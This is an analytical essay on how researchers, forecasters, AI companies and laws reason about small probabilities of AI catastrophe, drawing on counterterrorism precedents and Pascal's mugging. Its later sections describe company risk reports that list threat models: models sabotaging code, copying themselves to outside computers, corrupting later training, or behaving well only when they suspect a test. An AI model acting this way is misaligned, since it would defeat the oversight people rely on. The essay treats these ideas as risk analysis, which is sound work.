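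*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers during 2025, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the gravest risks from AI. The fear is that systems able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of their own successors. Academics were more sceptical than employees of the leading companies. Company staff may know more about what is coming, or they may have joined because they already expected AI to be powerful. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

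Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In a survey at a February 2026 meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, the 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the usual median among AI researchers in general.

The best-known source for that lower figure is a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four wordings, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result is robust. The similar medians do show that small changes of wording made little difference, but all four questions asked for percentages, so they don't address the worry about odds.

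Critics object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but declined after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk.

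If other sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the survey exaggerates the profession's concern. Only about 14% of those invited answered, and about half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If everyone else would have given a lower figure, only about 7% of those invited would put it at 5% or more. That is very unlikely, since most people who ignore surveys do so because they are busy, but with so few responses the true median could easily be below 5%.

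*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey with an open question that gives a very different impression. The Centre's team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and most did not name an existential threat. The team was studying how researchers perceive risk and did not treat them as forecasters.

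A researcher can easily put the chance of extinction at 5% in a survey and still say that disinformation worries her most because she sees it every day. But critics of the AI Impacts survey have a point if she had never thought about extinction before reading the questionnaire. In that case, her estimate may be no more informative than the public's, and averaging thousands of such answers would not make them more informative.

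### Who took part

The forecasting tournament's participants were also self-selected. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were more likely to have heard arguments for AI risk from friends. Just over half of the experts dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so more willing to believe that the risk is high.

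Superforecasters are also a selected group, because they earned the title on short-range questions, where the best answer is often that little will change. In the tournament's accuracy check, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Success on short-range questions may teach people to distrust dramatic predictions, which is a good habit in most years but dangerous before a real break with the past.

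When Hadshar compared the estimates, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, about five times the superforecasters' median but below the experts'. The superforecasters' median therefore doesn't represent the views of all respected forecasters.

Because of this selection, we can't use the gap between 0.38% and 3% to measure how much AI expertise by itself raises a person's estimate. The gap also doesn't show that the experts slid from the possible to the probable. The sceptics and worried experts who argued for eight weeks disagreed about how quickly AI would surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, which are all questions about likelihood. But when well-informed people look at the same evidence and reach estimates more than a hundredfold apart,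 as experts on nuclear terrorism also have, the evidence cannot have determined either estimate.

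## Is a one percent chance enough?

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below one percent, and the typical AI expert put it above that. Some people think a government doesn't need to decide who is right, because even a one percent chance of an enormous loss is enough reason to act. The best-known version of this idea comes from American counterterrorism.

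### Cheney's rule

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet told Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. According to a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". Suskind read the passage aloud in the PBS NewsHour segment *The One Percent Doctrine*.

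According to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, Cheney also called the threat a "low-probability, high-impact event". So he knew it was unlikely, but he proposed leaving the probability out of the decision once it reached one percent.

Suskind writes that this standard shaped the administration's responses for years. Promotional text for his book, reproduced in SourceWatch's *The One Percent Doctrine (book 2006)*, says the standard drove the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. That can't be right about Afghanistan, because American forces began bombing the country in October 2001, a month before the meeting. The claim is more plausible for Iraq, where a review in Consortium News says the doctrine pushed aside the CIA, which had found no connection between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Still, a single remark isn't enough to show that the administration would have stayed out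 of Iraq without it.

### Allison on one percent and twenty percent

Graham Allison, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon under President Clinton, defends a milder version. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he argues that the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is "relatively insignificant" when deciding how to respond. He says a bomb in Times Square at noon on a working day would kill all of the half a million people within half a mile. He adds that Cold War officials thought nuclear war unlikely but still did everything feasible to prevent it.

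Michael Levi debated Allison online about how likely such an attack was, but agreed that the exact answer wasn't very important. In *More Nuclear Terrorism*, a post on an arms control blog, Lewis asked what, in that case, the two were arguing about.

In that debate Allison said that risk equals probability times consequences, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. He cites a RAND estimate that a nuclear explosion at the port of Long Beach would cost more than $3 trillion. If we leave out the deaths, removing a 1% chance of that loss is worth $30 billion, and removing a 20% chance is worth $600 billion. Allison is therefore right about cheap precautions, such as a $10 billion programme that removed the danger, perhaps by locking up uranium, because it would be worthwhile at either probability. He is wrong about expensive ones, such as a $200 billion programme, which would be worthwhile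 only at 20%.

The two figures also imply very different risks over a decade. Allison relies partly on Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who told Congress in March 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that this compounds to nearly 90% over ten years. No such explosion occurred in the next ten years, an outcome that had an 11% chance at Garwin's rate and a 90% chance at 1% a year.

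Mueller, as quoted by Allison, answers that the mere possibility of something terrible "shouldn't send us into hysterics", but he doesn't conclude that governments should do nothing. A Cato Institute chapter on nuclear alarmism argues much the same. It accepts that cost-effective measures against nuclear terrorism may be justified because the damage would be so great, but objects to acting without weighing the consequences. In 1994 the Clinton administration was apparently ready to fight North Korea over its nuclear programme, although the Pentagon estimated that a full-scale war could kill a million people.

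Allison replies that warning about a danger can prevent it. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and Allison credits the warning with setting off the diplomacy that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2009 he counted only eight and a half nuclear states, with North Korea as the half. The Cato chapter offers a different explanation, that many countries able to build the bomb, such as Canada, never wanted it. The small number of nuclear states isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but Kennedy's example supports diplomacy much better than it supports war.

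Allison also criticizes Mueller's twenty-barrier calculation. He says that terrorists could skip some of the steps and would have finished others before they tried to get uranium, so Mueller shouldn't assign those steps a chance of failure. This is a fair objection to a low estimate, but Allison would have little reason to make it if a 1% chance and a 20% chance called for the same response.

### Iraq as a precaution

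Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, treat the invasion of Iraq as a case of the precautionary principle. The Bush administration held that Saddam Hussein had to prove he had no weapons of mass destruction, much as some environmentalists want a manufacturer to prove that a chemical is safe. He could hardly have met that demand. If he had handed over some weapons, officials would have suspected he was hiding more, and if he had denied having any, they would have accused him of stonewalling. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, later said the administration had treated weapons that were "unaccounted for" as "existing".

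Stern and Wiener do not dismiss small probabilities. They calculate that a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year, and they would add something because people mind one mass disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. But they want governments to count everything a precaution does:

net benefit = (reduction in the target risk + other benefits) − (costs + new risks)

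The invasion created many new risks. It could help al-Qaeda recruit, tie down troops needed elsewhere, and lead Iran and North Korea to build weapons faster. It could also scatter Iraq's weapons and expertise instead of destroying them, a danger that would have been greater if Iraq had had the weapons. Looters took 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had warned the Americans to guard. And after a false alarm, other countries might not believe a later warning that was true.

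By mid-2005, one count put civilian deaths from the war at about 24,000, while a survey of Iraqi households suggested 100,000 or more. If the war had completely removed Stern and Wiener's illustrative 1% risk, it would have taken nearly five years to save as many lives as the lower count and twenty years to match the higher one. Terrorists might also have got such a weapon from places other than Iraq.

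One group of economists estimated before the Iraq War that removing Hussein would save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year. Stern and Wiener object that this estimate assumes he would have kept killing at the same rate and whatever replaced him would kill nobody. A later study put the war's costs up to 2005 at $428 billion and its benefits at $116 billion, without counting any effect on terrorism.

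Some of these figures come from hindsight, but officials could have made rough estimates in advance. In 2002 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the war would cost between about $100 billion and nearly $2 trillion over a decade. Stern and Wiener want a White House office to review such estimates before a preventive war, as one already does for environmental rules. They think many people asked the wrong question about Iraq by asking whether the weapons were real. A real threat may not justify a war that makes things worse, and a cheap, safe precaution may be justified even when the threat is uncertain.

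Evans (2012) makes a similar complaint in *Nightmare Scenario* about the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An official inquiry found that the radiation would cause either no cancers or too few to detect. The United States nevertheless built no new nuclear plants for 30 years, and Evans argues that the coal and oil plants it built instead surely did far more harm. He gives no figures, but air pollution from coal does kill people every year.

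### What a one percent chance is worth

A person can reject Cheney's rule and still act on a one percent chance. The table compares two dangers, each with a 1% chance of happening. One would cause a loss of 1,000 and the other a loss of 100,000. In each case, a precaution that costs 20 would eliminate the danger.

| Loss | Expected loss | Is it worth paying 20? | Most the doctrine would pay | Chance at which 20 breaks even |
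|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | No | 1,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes | 100,000 | 0.02% |

A precaution that costs 20 and removes a one percent chance of losing 1,000 saves only 10 on average. Under Cheney's rule, it is still worth buying, because the rule treats the loss as certain. If the possible loss is 100,000, multiplying it by its probability also justifies the precaution, without treating disaster as certain. That calculation justifies spending up to 1,000, while Cheney's rule justifies spending up to 100,000.

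Someone who would be ruined by losing $1,000 might reasonably pay $20 to avoid a 1% chance of it, even though the expected loss is only $10. People do the same when they insure their houses. Nobody could absorb the loss from extinction, so there is a case for spending more than the expected loss to prevent it, but anyone making that case has to show how much more. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty means spending a hundred times the expected loss, and it would be surprising if that were always the right amount.

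The doctrine also leads to odd conclusions about partial success. If a policy cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 2%, it prevents nine-tenths of the expected harm, but someone who treats anything above one percent as certain would see no improvement. Allison's claim has the same weakness. If it hardly matters whether the chance is 20% or 1%, governments have little reason to reduce it from 20% to 1%, yet he wants them to do so. When either choice could lead to a worst case, a follower of the doctrine may have to treat two incompatible disasters as certain.

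### Small chances in the AI debate

Few prominent AI warnings from 2025 and 2026 rely on a small chance of extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, and in October Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50%. Some arguments from this period still resemble the one percent doctrine because their recommended response doesn't depend on the odds, while others rely on expected loss.

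The October 2025 appeal for a ban on superintelligence is closer to the doctrine. Its signatories listed "potential human extinction" among their concerns, and they would demand the same scientific consensus and public support before lifting the ban whether the chance was 1% or 50%. Unlike Cheney, they said what evidence would change the policy. Stuart Russell, defending the appeal, said the technology had, according to its developers, "a significant chance to cause human extinction". That is an expected-loss argument without a number, since it would be weaker if the chance were insignificant.

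In September 2026 Paul Christiano put the chance of an irreversible loss of control within a year at 4%, and asked for stronger safety measures and a slowdown if necessary. This is also an expected-loss argument, because a reader who thought the true figure was 0.04% would have reason to want less done. Samuel Marks's statement the same month that AI "could cause human extinction" fits neither form, because on its own it contains no recommendation.

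The simplest calculation is in a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers from October 16, 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, another mathematician, had won a Fields Medal that summer and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, although he was much less worried than Tsimerman. He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, "then surely that's worth doing", because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

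Tsimerman's 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 8.2 million lives on average. If he had meant a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk was 10%, it would save 820,000. The institute could achieve the larger reduction on average if it had a 1% chance of finding a method that cut the risk by ten percentage points. Nobody knows whether it has such a chance. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more.

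The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number, because the precaution takes up the careers of only a few dozen mathematicians. If the reduction were ten thousand times smaller, the work would still save 820 lives on average, which is a good result for so few people. The conclusion does depend on the work not making AI more dangerous, for example by helping companies build stronger systems sooner.

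Gowers also ties the size of the response to the size of the risk. He wonders whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and made no big effort to reduce that chance. Under Cheney's rule, a 1% chance would be enough to require that effort.

### Pascal's mugging

Gowers's estimate could be ten thousand times too high without changing his conclusion, and it is natural to ask how much further the argument can go. A stranger with no weapon stops a man in the street and asks for his wallet. In return, the stranger promises to save a trillion lives tomorrow by magic. The man thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that this is true:

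10¹² lives × 1/10¹⁵ = 0.001 lives

A thousandth of a life may not seem worth a wallet, so the stranger raises his offer to 10¹⁸ lives. If the man believes him as much as before, the expected number of lives saved is now 1,000, and he should hand over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Unlike Pascal's wager, which involves an infinite reward, it uses only finite numbers, and the man's multiplication is correct.

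Mueller and Stewart think risk analysis still works when a very large loss has a very small probability, and that the problem is people's ability to use the result. This is a good answer for terrorism, where losses are limited and insurers can check the odds. It doesn't help the man with the wallet, who has used the result exactly as the method requires.

One response is to believe the stranger less as his promises grow. If a promise a million times larger is a million times less likely to be true, the expected number of lives stays at 0.001. That seems right for someone who can name any figure he likes, but it doesn't answer Gowers's argument, because the eight billion people in that argument actually exist.

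Counting only people alive today also limits the force of Pascal's mugging, because a one in eight billion chance of saving everyone is then worth only one life. With the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's 2013 calculation, the same chance is worth 1.25 million lives, and a donation that reduced the risk even minutely could outweigh almost any other use of the money. The mugging is therefore a problem for people who follow maxipok for the sake of those future lives, but mostly not for people whose concern is their own children.

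### The price of ignoring tiny chances

The simplest answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed a limit of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Either limit would justify dismissing a sufficiently implausible mugger, but Buffon's is 200 billion times higher, and it is hard to see what fact could settle which is right.

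Any fixed limit treats risks just above and just below it very differently. Under Buffon's limit of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 9,999 chance of extinction would count as about 800,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in 10,001 chance would count as none. A driver who applied this limit to each short trip would never fasten her seat belt, because her chance of dying on any one of them is far below 1 in 10,000, even though the danger over a lifetime of driving is considerable. She could avoid this by considering all her trips together. But then someone has to decide which risks to group, and that choice can determine whether a risk is ignored. An analyst could divide a 5% chance of AI catastrophe into a thousand detailed scenarios, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, and ignore every one of them.

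Discounting small probabilities can also stop people from cooperating. Imagine a $1 billion research programme that would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. It would save 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. Suppose a million people are each asked to give $1,000 to fund it. Each contribution reduces the risk by only 1 in 10 billion, so under Buffon's limit each person should refuse, and the programme gets no money even though they all think it is an excellent use of a billion dollars.

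Other philosophers prefer to limit value instead of probability, so that extra lives count for less and less as the total grows. The mugger then can't make his offer attractive just by promising larger numbers. But someone close to the limit would care very little whether a disaster killed a trillion people or a thousand trillion, and would refuse to take even a slight risk to save the rest. All these remedies have implausible implications like this, and many philosophers accept one only because giving the mugger the wallet seems worse.

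### Where "the estimates are not tiny" stops working

In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price denies that the problem of Pascal's mugging applies to AI. He accepts that any practical response to the mugging has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. The stranger who makes the threat in Pascal's mugging has no expertise, but many of the people worried about AI are leading scientists in the field, and the probabilities they give are far from tiny.

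The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a similar reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which defends the argument that a superintelligent AI could keep a destructive goal instead of reasoning its way to a better one. He concludes that the risk is "nonzero", then worries in a footnote that readers will take this to mean very small. He says he is not making a Pascal's Wager-type argument, and puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around Toby Ord's 10%. His paper establishes only that the risk is above zero, and the 10% rests on arguments he makes in a book.

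This reply fails if the estimate is too small, and the cutoff depends partly on what counts as "tiny". The table gives the expected number of deaths among eight billion people for several probabilities of extinction.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | Close to Häggström's estimate of existential risk |
| 3% | 240 million | AI experts in 2022, by 2100 |
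| 0.38% | 30 million | Superforecasters in 2022, by 2100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Buffon's limit |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Price's rough limit for acceptable risk |
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | |

The reply holds for the first three rows. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over 78 years, gives each person about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying this way each year. That is five times the level at which regulators start to treat a risk as unacceptable. A risk would reach that level at about 0.08% over the same period, so an estimate below 0.08% is not clearly large enough by the ordinary standards of public safety.

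Below Buffon's limit, Price and Häggström can't say that the probabilities are too large for the mugging to matter, but they could still argue that the expected deaths justify some spending. One study of the Iraq war valued an American life at $6.5 million. If everyone's life is worth that much, removing a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction is worth about $5 billion, which would pay for a good deal of research but not for halting an industry. Anyone who wanted a halt at those odds would have to count future generations, and would then have to answer the mugging objection. Price's suggested limit for AI is a thousand times below Buffon's, so he can't use his reply to the mugging to defend the whole range of risks he thinks unacceptable.

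David Thorstad estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Other people's higher estimates don't refute his, but they do raise the question of how confident he can be that they are wrong. If he thought there was a 1% chance that an estimate of 3% was right, his own estimate would have to be at least 0.03%. To stay at 1 in 5 million, he would have to give the 3% estimate less than about a 1 in 150,000 chance of being right.

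This argument is powerful, but it would work for almost any alarming forecast by a distinguished person. Someone who gave Garwin a 1% chance of being right in 2007 would have had to put the risk of a nuclear explosion in a Western city at 0.2% a year or more. The weight an expert's estimate deserves depends on the expert's evidence and record, and no expert has a record of predicting extinction.

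The reply also covers only the chance of catastrophe, but a decision depends on how much an action would change that chance. A law that cut a 3% risk by a tenth would lower it by 3 in 1,000, a difference legislators can weigh like any other. Someone who gives $1,000 to the research programme lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. Even if the chance of extinction were 50%, that donor would be acting on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, as in Pascal's mugging.

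## How AI companies and laws treat dangers they cannot rule out

When AI companies decide how to handle a dangerous model, they usually ask whether it might have a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They rarely start from a probability of catastrophe. If they can't show that the model lacks the ability, they add safeguards and usually release it anyway. The head teacher who cancels a beach trip because nobody can prove that no child will drown also demands proof of safety, but responds to the lack of it with a ban.

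### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company's rules required these protections for any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but "could not rule out the need" for the protections.

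Anthropic shifted the burden of proof in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold, so a doubtful result counted against the model.

Anthropic required more than a bare possibility of danger before applying the protections. It had released an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without them because it judged that model far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks related to these weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. "Could not rule out" therefore meant that the test results no longer clearly distinguished Opus 4 from a dangerous model.

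The protections also had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic added classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also tightened its security against theft of the model, and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

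Whether a danger that can't be ruled out justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose safeguards cost 1 and would prevent an average loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A company whose tests can't show that the chance is below 1% should add them, so "cannot rule out" works as a rough probability threshold. If the only way to prevent the loss were to withdraw the model at a cost of 50, the threshold would be 50%, and failing to rule out the danger would be far from enough to justify withdrawal. Dick Cheney's one percent doctrine ignored how the threshold changes with the cost of the response.

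OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that its new agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as having "High" biological capability and turned on the safeguards for that level. It did the same for GPT-5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological dangers, praised the precaution in its publication *Risky Business*.

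### A possibility that proved real

A later decision was more burdensome for OpenAI. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

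By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user account.

One correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are right. But a company has a better reason to act early on AI abilities than American officials had on terrorism. Models have been improving steadily, so if tests can't distinguish the current model from a dangerous one, next year's may well be dangerous.

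OpenAI released Astra anyway, having concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That is a judgement about both likelihood and severity, but the company gave no probability. It did report that, in one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

To estimate the probability of harm from a refusal rate, someone has to judge how many attackers would try, what they could do with the answers and how often other defences would fail. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and monitors to catch what the model fails to refuse.

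### When the company can rule out very little

A rule that depends on ruling out dangers becomes less useful as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the public log of changes to its policy that "confidently ruling out" the threshold for models that could automate AI research was becoming increasingly difficult. The company admitted that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If a company cannot rule out a danger for any new model, the rule no longer helps it decide which models need extra care.

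Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 keeps the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but for future dangers it relies less on fixed levels and more on arguments about overall risk. Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that, for example, people using their models will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is closer to probabilistic reasoning, although the policy gives no number for "significantly".

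Anthropic also gave up its earlier commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument, but it does not promise this in every case. The argument about competitors may be right, but it would allow Anthropic to judge a risk to be high and still go ahead because others would impose it anyway. Its board and an independent trust would then have to approve the report on the risk.

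OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* still has two thresholds: High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could open "unprecedented new pathways". Both definitions depend on what a model could do and how bad that would be. OpenAI considers how likely the harm is later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

A cautious rule also does little good if the safeguards are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company also revised the favourable assessment of its safeguards it had published in February.

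### What "low risk" means in a company report

Anthropic now publishes reports that rate, in words, the overall danger from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave a rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for this kind of danger to "low", and in November it gave its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the same rating.

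According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, these reports "quantify risk". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's account of the August report, describes how. The company considered eight ways a model could do catastrophic harm, such as planting flaws in software, copying itself to outside computers, or corrupting the training of later models. It then divided the risk into types of bad behaviour and expressed each as a product of three terms, which are in effect how likely the behaviour is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to stop it. Carlsmith's calculation has the same structure, but it uses percentages where the report uses words such as "high" and "somewhat low".

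Nobody can multiply words. For bad behaviour that the company has already seen, the three grades are high, low and low. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 10%, the product is 0.9%:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

If "low" means 1%, the product is 0.009%, a hundred times smaller. Two readers could therefore accept every grade in the report and still reach results that far apart. For simplicity, this calculation treats the grade for harm as the chance that the behaviour would be catastrophic if nobody stopped it.

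The grades summarise real evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for an earlier model, covers experience with previous models, monitoring of training, and tests of whether the model can keep secrets or reason without leaving a readable trace. This evidence describes how models have behaved so far, and the company has to judge what that behaviour implies about the risk of catastrophe.

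Much of the August argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic noticing. If that is true, finding no evidence of secret sabotage is good evidence that there is none. When the weapons inspectors described earlier found nothing, the chance of hidden weapons fell from 50% to 17%. If their search had been only 20% likely to find any weapons that were there, the chance would have fallen only to 44%. Tests of an AI are a weaker search if the model can tell that it is being tested. If a model suspected a test in nearly every case, its good behaviour would prove less, though the suspicion wouldn't show that it was hiding anything.

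A verbal rating can also obscure why it changed. In its September report on the Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic said it had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of "increased uncertainty" after incidents in tests of hacking ability. From the rating alone, a reader could not tell whether the company thought catastrophe was more likely or had become less sure of its estimate. Lohn's method for separating belief from ignorance would show the difference.

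Outsiders check some of this work. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the argument behind one of Anthropic's February ratings and saw unpublished material. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and Anthropic's chief executive has to approve them. Anthropic's statements are mostly reassuring, unlike those in the counterterrorism reports that Mueller and Stewart criticised, but they are just as hard for readers to check.

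### Who has to prove what

Laws can put the burden of proof on a developer or on the government. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to a disaster, wording that Anthropic (2026) also recommends for national law. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. "Foreseeable and material" excludes a danger that someone has merely imagined, but it sets no numerical threshold for likelihood, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance counts.

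Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of large-scale harms, including loss of control over AI. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The burden is therefore on the developer, but the developer also chooses what counts as acceptable and may express its estimates in words such as "low" instead of percentages.

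Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. In November, Reason magazine described the bill as outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Under such a ban, the government has to show that a system belongs to the forbidden class, but not that it would probably hurt anyone. The probability of harm matters when legislators decide whether to pass the ban, since a ban that would be wise if the chance of extinction were 20% might be a serious mistake if it were one in a million.

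Anthropic's bill, which it had been circulating privately in Congress, would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's account in October 2026. This heavy burden of proof is reasonable because blocking a model is far more disruptive than adding a filter, and a court can stop officials from using vague fears to punish a company they dislike.

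But "imminent" is a poor test for a danger that might give little warning. A judge who accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade could still find that no particular model was about to cause a catastrophe, and so leave every model on the market. By the time the danger was imminent, a model might already have copied itself somewhere the court couldn't reach. Anthropic adds its own safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, but under its bill officials would need much stronger evidence than that to act, although they would be taking a much more drastic step.

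### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They base this obligation on the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, which they argue is a general principle of international law. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and rely on the claim that it is "non-zero".

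That premise is very weak, because almost any danger has a non-zero probability. One such danger is a future plague that only an advanced AI could stop, so the same reasoning could oblige states to build the AI as quickly as possible. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is more qualified. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, and states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective" measures. To decide whether a measure is cost-effective, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely the damage is.

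Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of an extinction-level catastrophe at 10% or higher. But that survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. Their note also cites a separate survey by AI Impacts, which did ask for probabilities. Combining the two surveys makes it seem that researchers who called a catastrophe plausible had called it fairly likely.

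Their conclusion could still hold with a better premise. They wrote that most experts who warn about extinction don't claim that it is highly probable, only that nobody can discount it. Since then, Hubinger, Christiano and Irving have all published substantial probability estimates, which a lawyer could use to support the conclusion. Even then, the duty would be to respond proportionately, which a state might do by requiring tests and incident reports. Lawyers also still disagree about how far the principle binds states.

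| Rule | Who has to show what | What it mainly turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Company safeguard triggers | Developer shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Possibility, backed by test results, and severity |
| SB 53 | Developer discloses how it handles catastrophic risks | Severity, with a loose test of likelihood |
| EU code of practice | Developer judges its own risks acceptable | Probability and severity |
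| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Government shows that a system is of a banned kind | Severity and what the system could do |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | High probability in the near future, and severity |
| Precautionary duty, as Druzin and colleagues argue it | States act without agreement on the odds | Possibility and severity |

### Numerical limits

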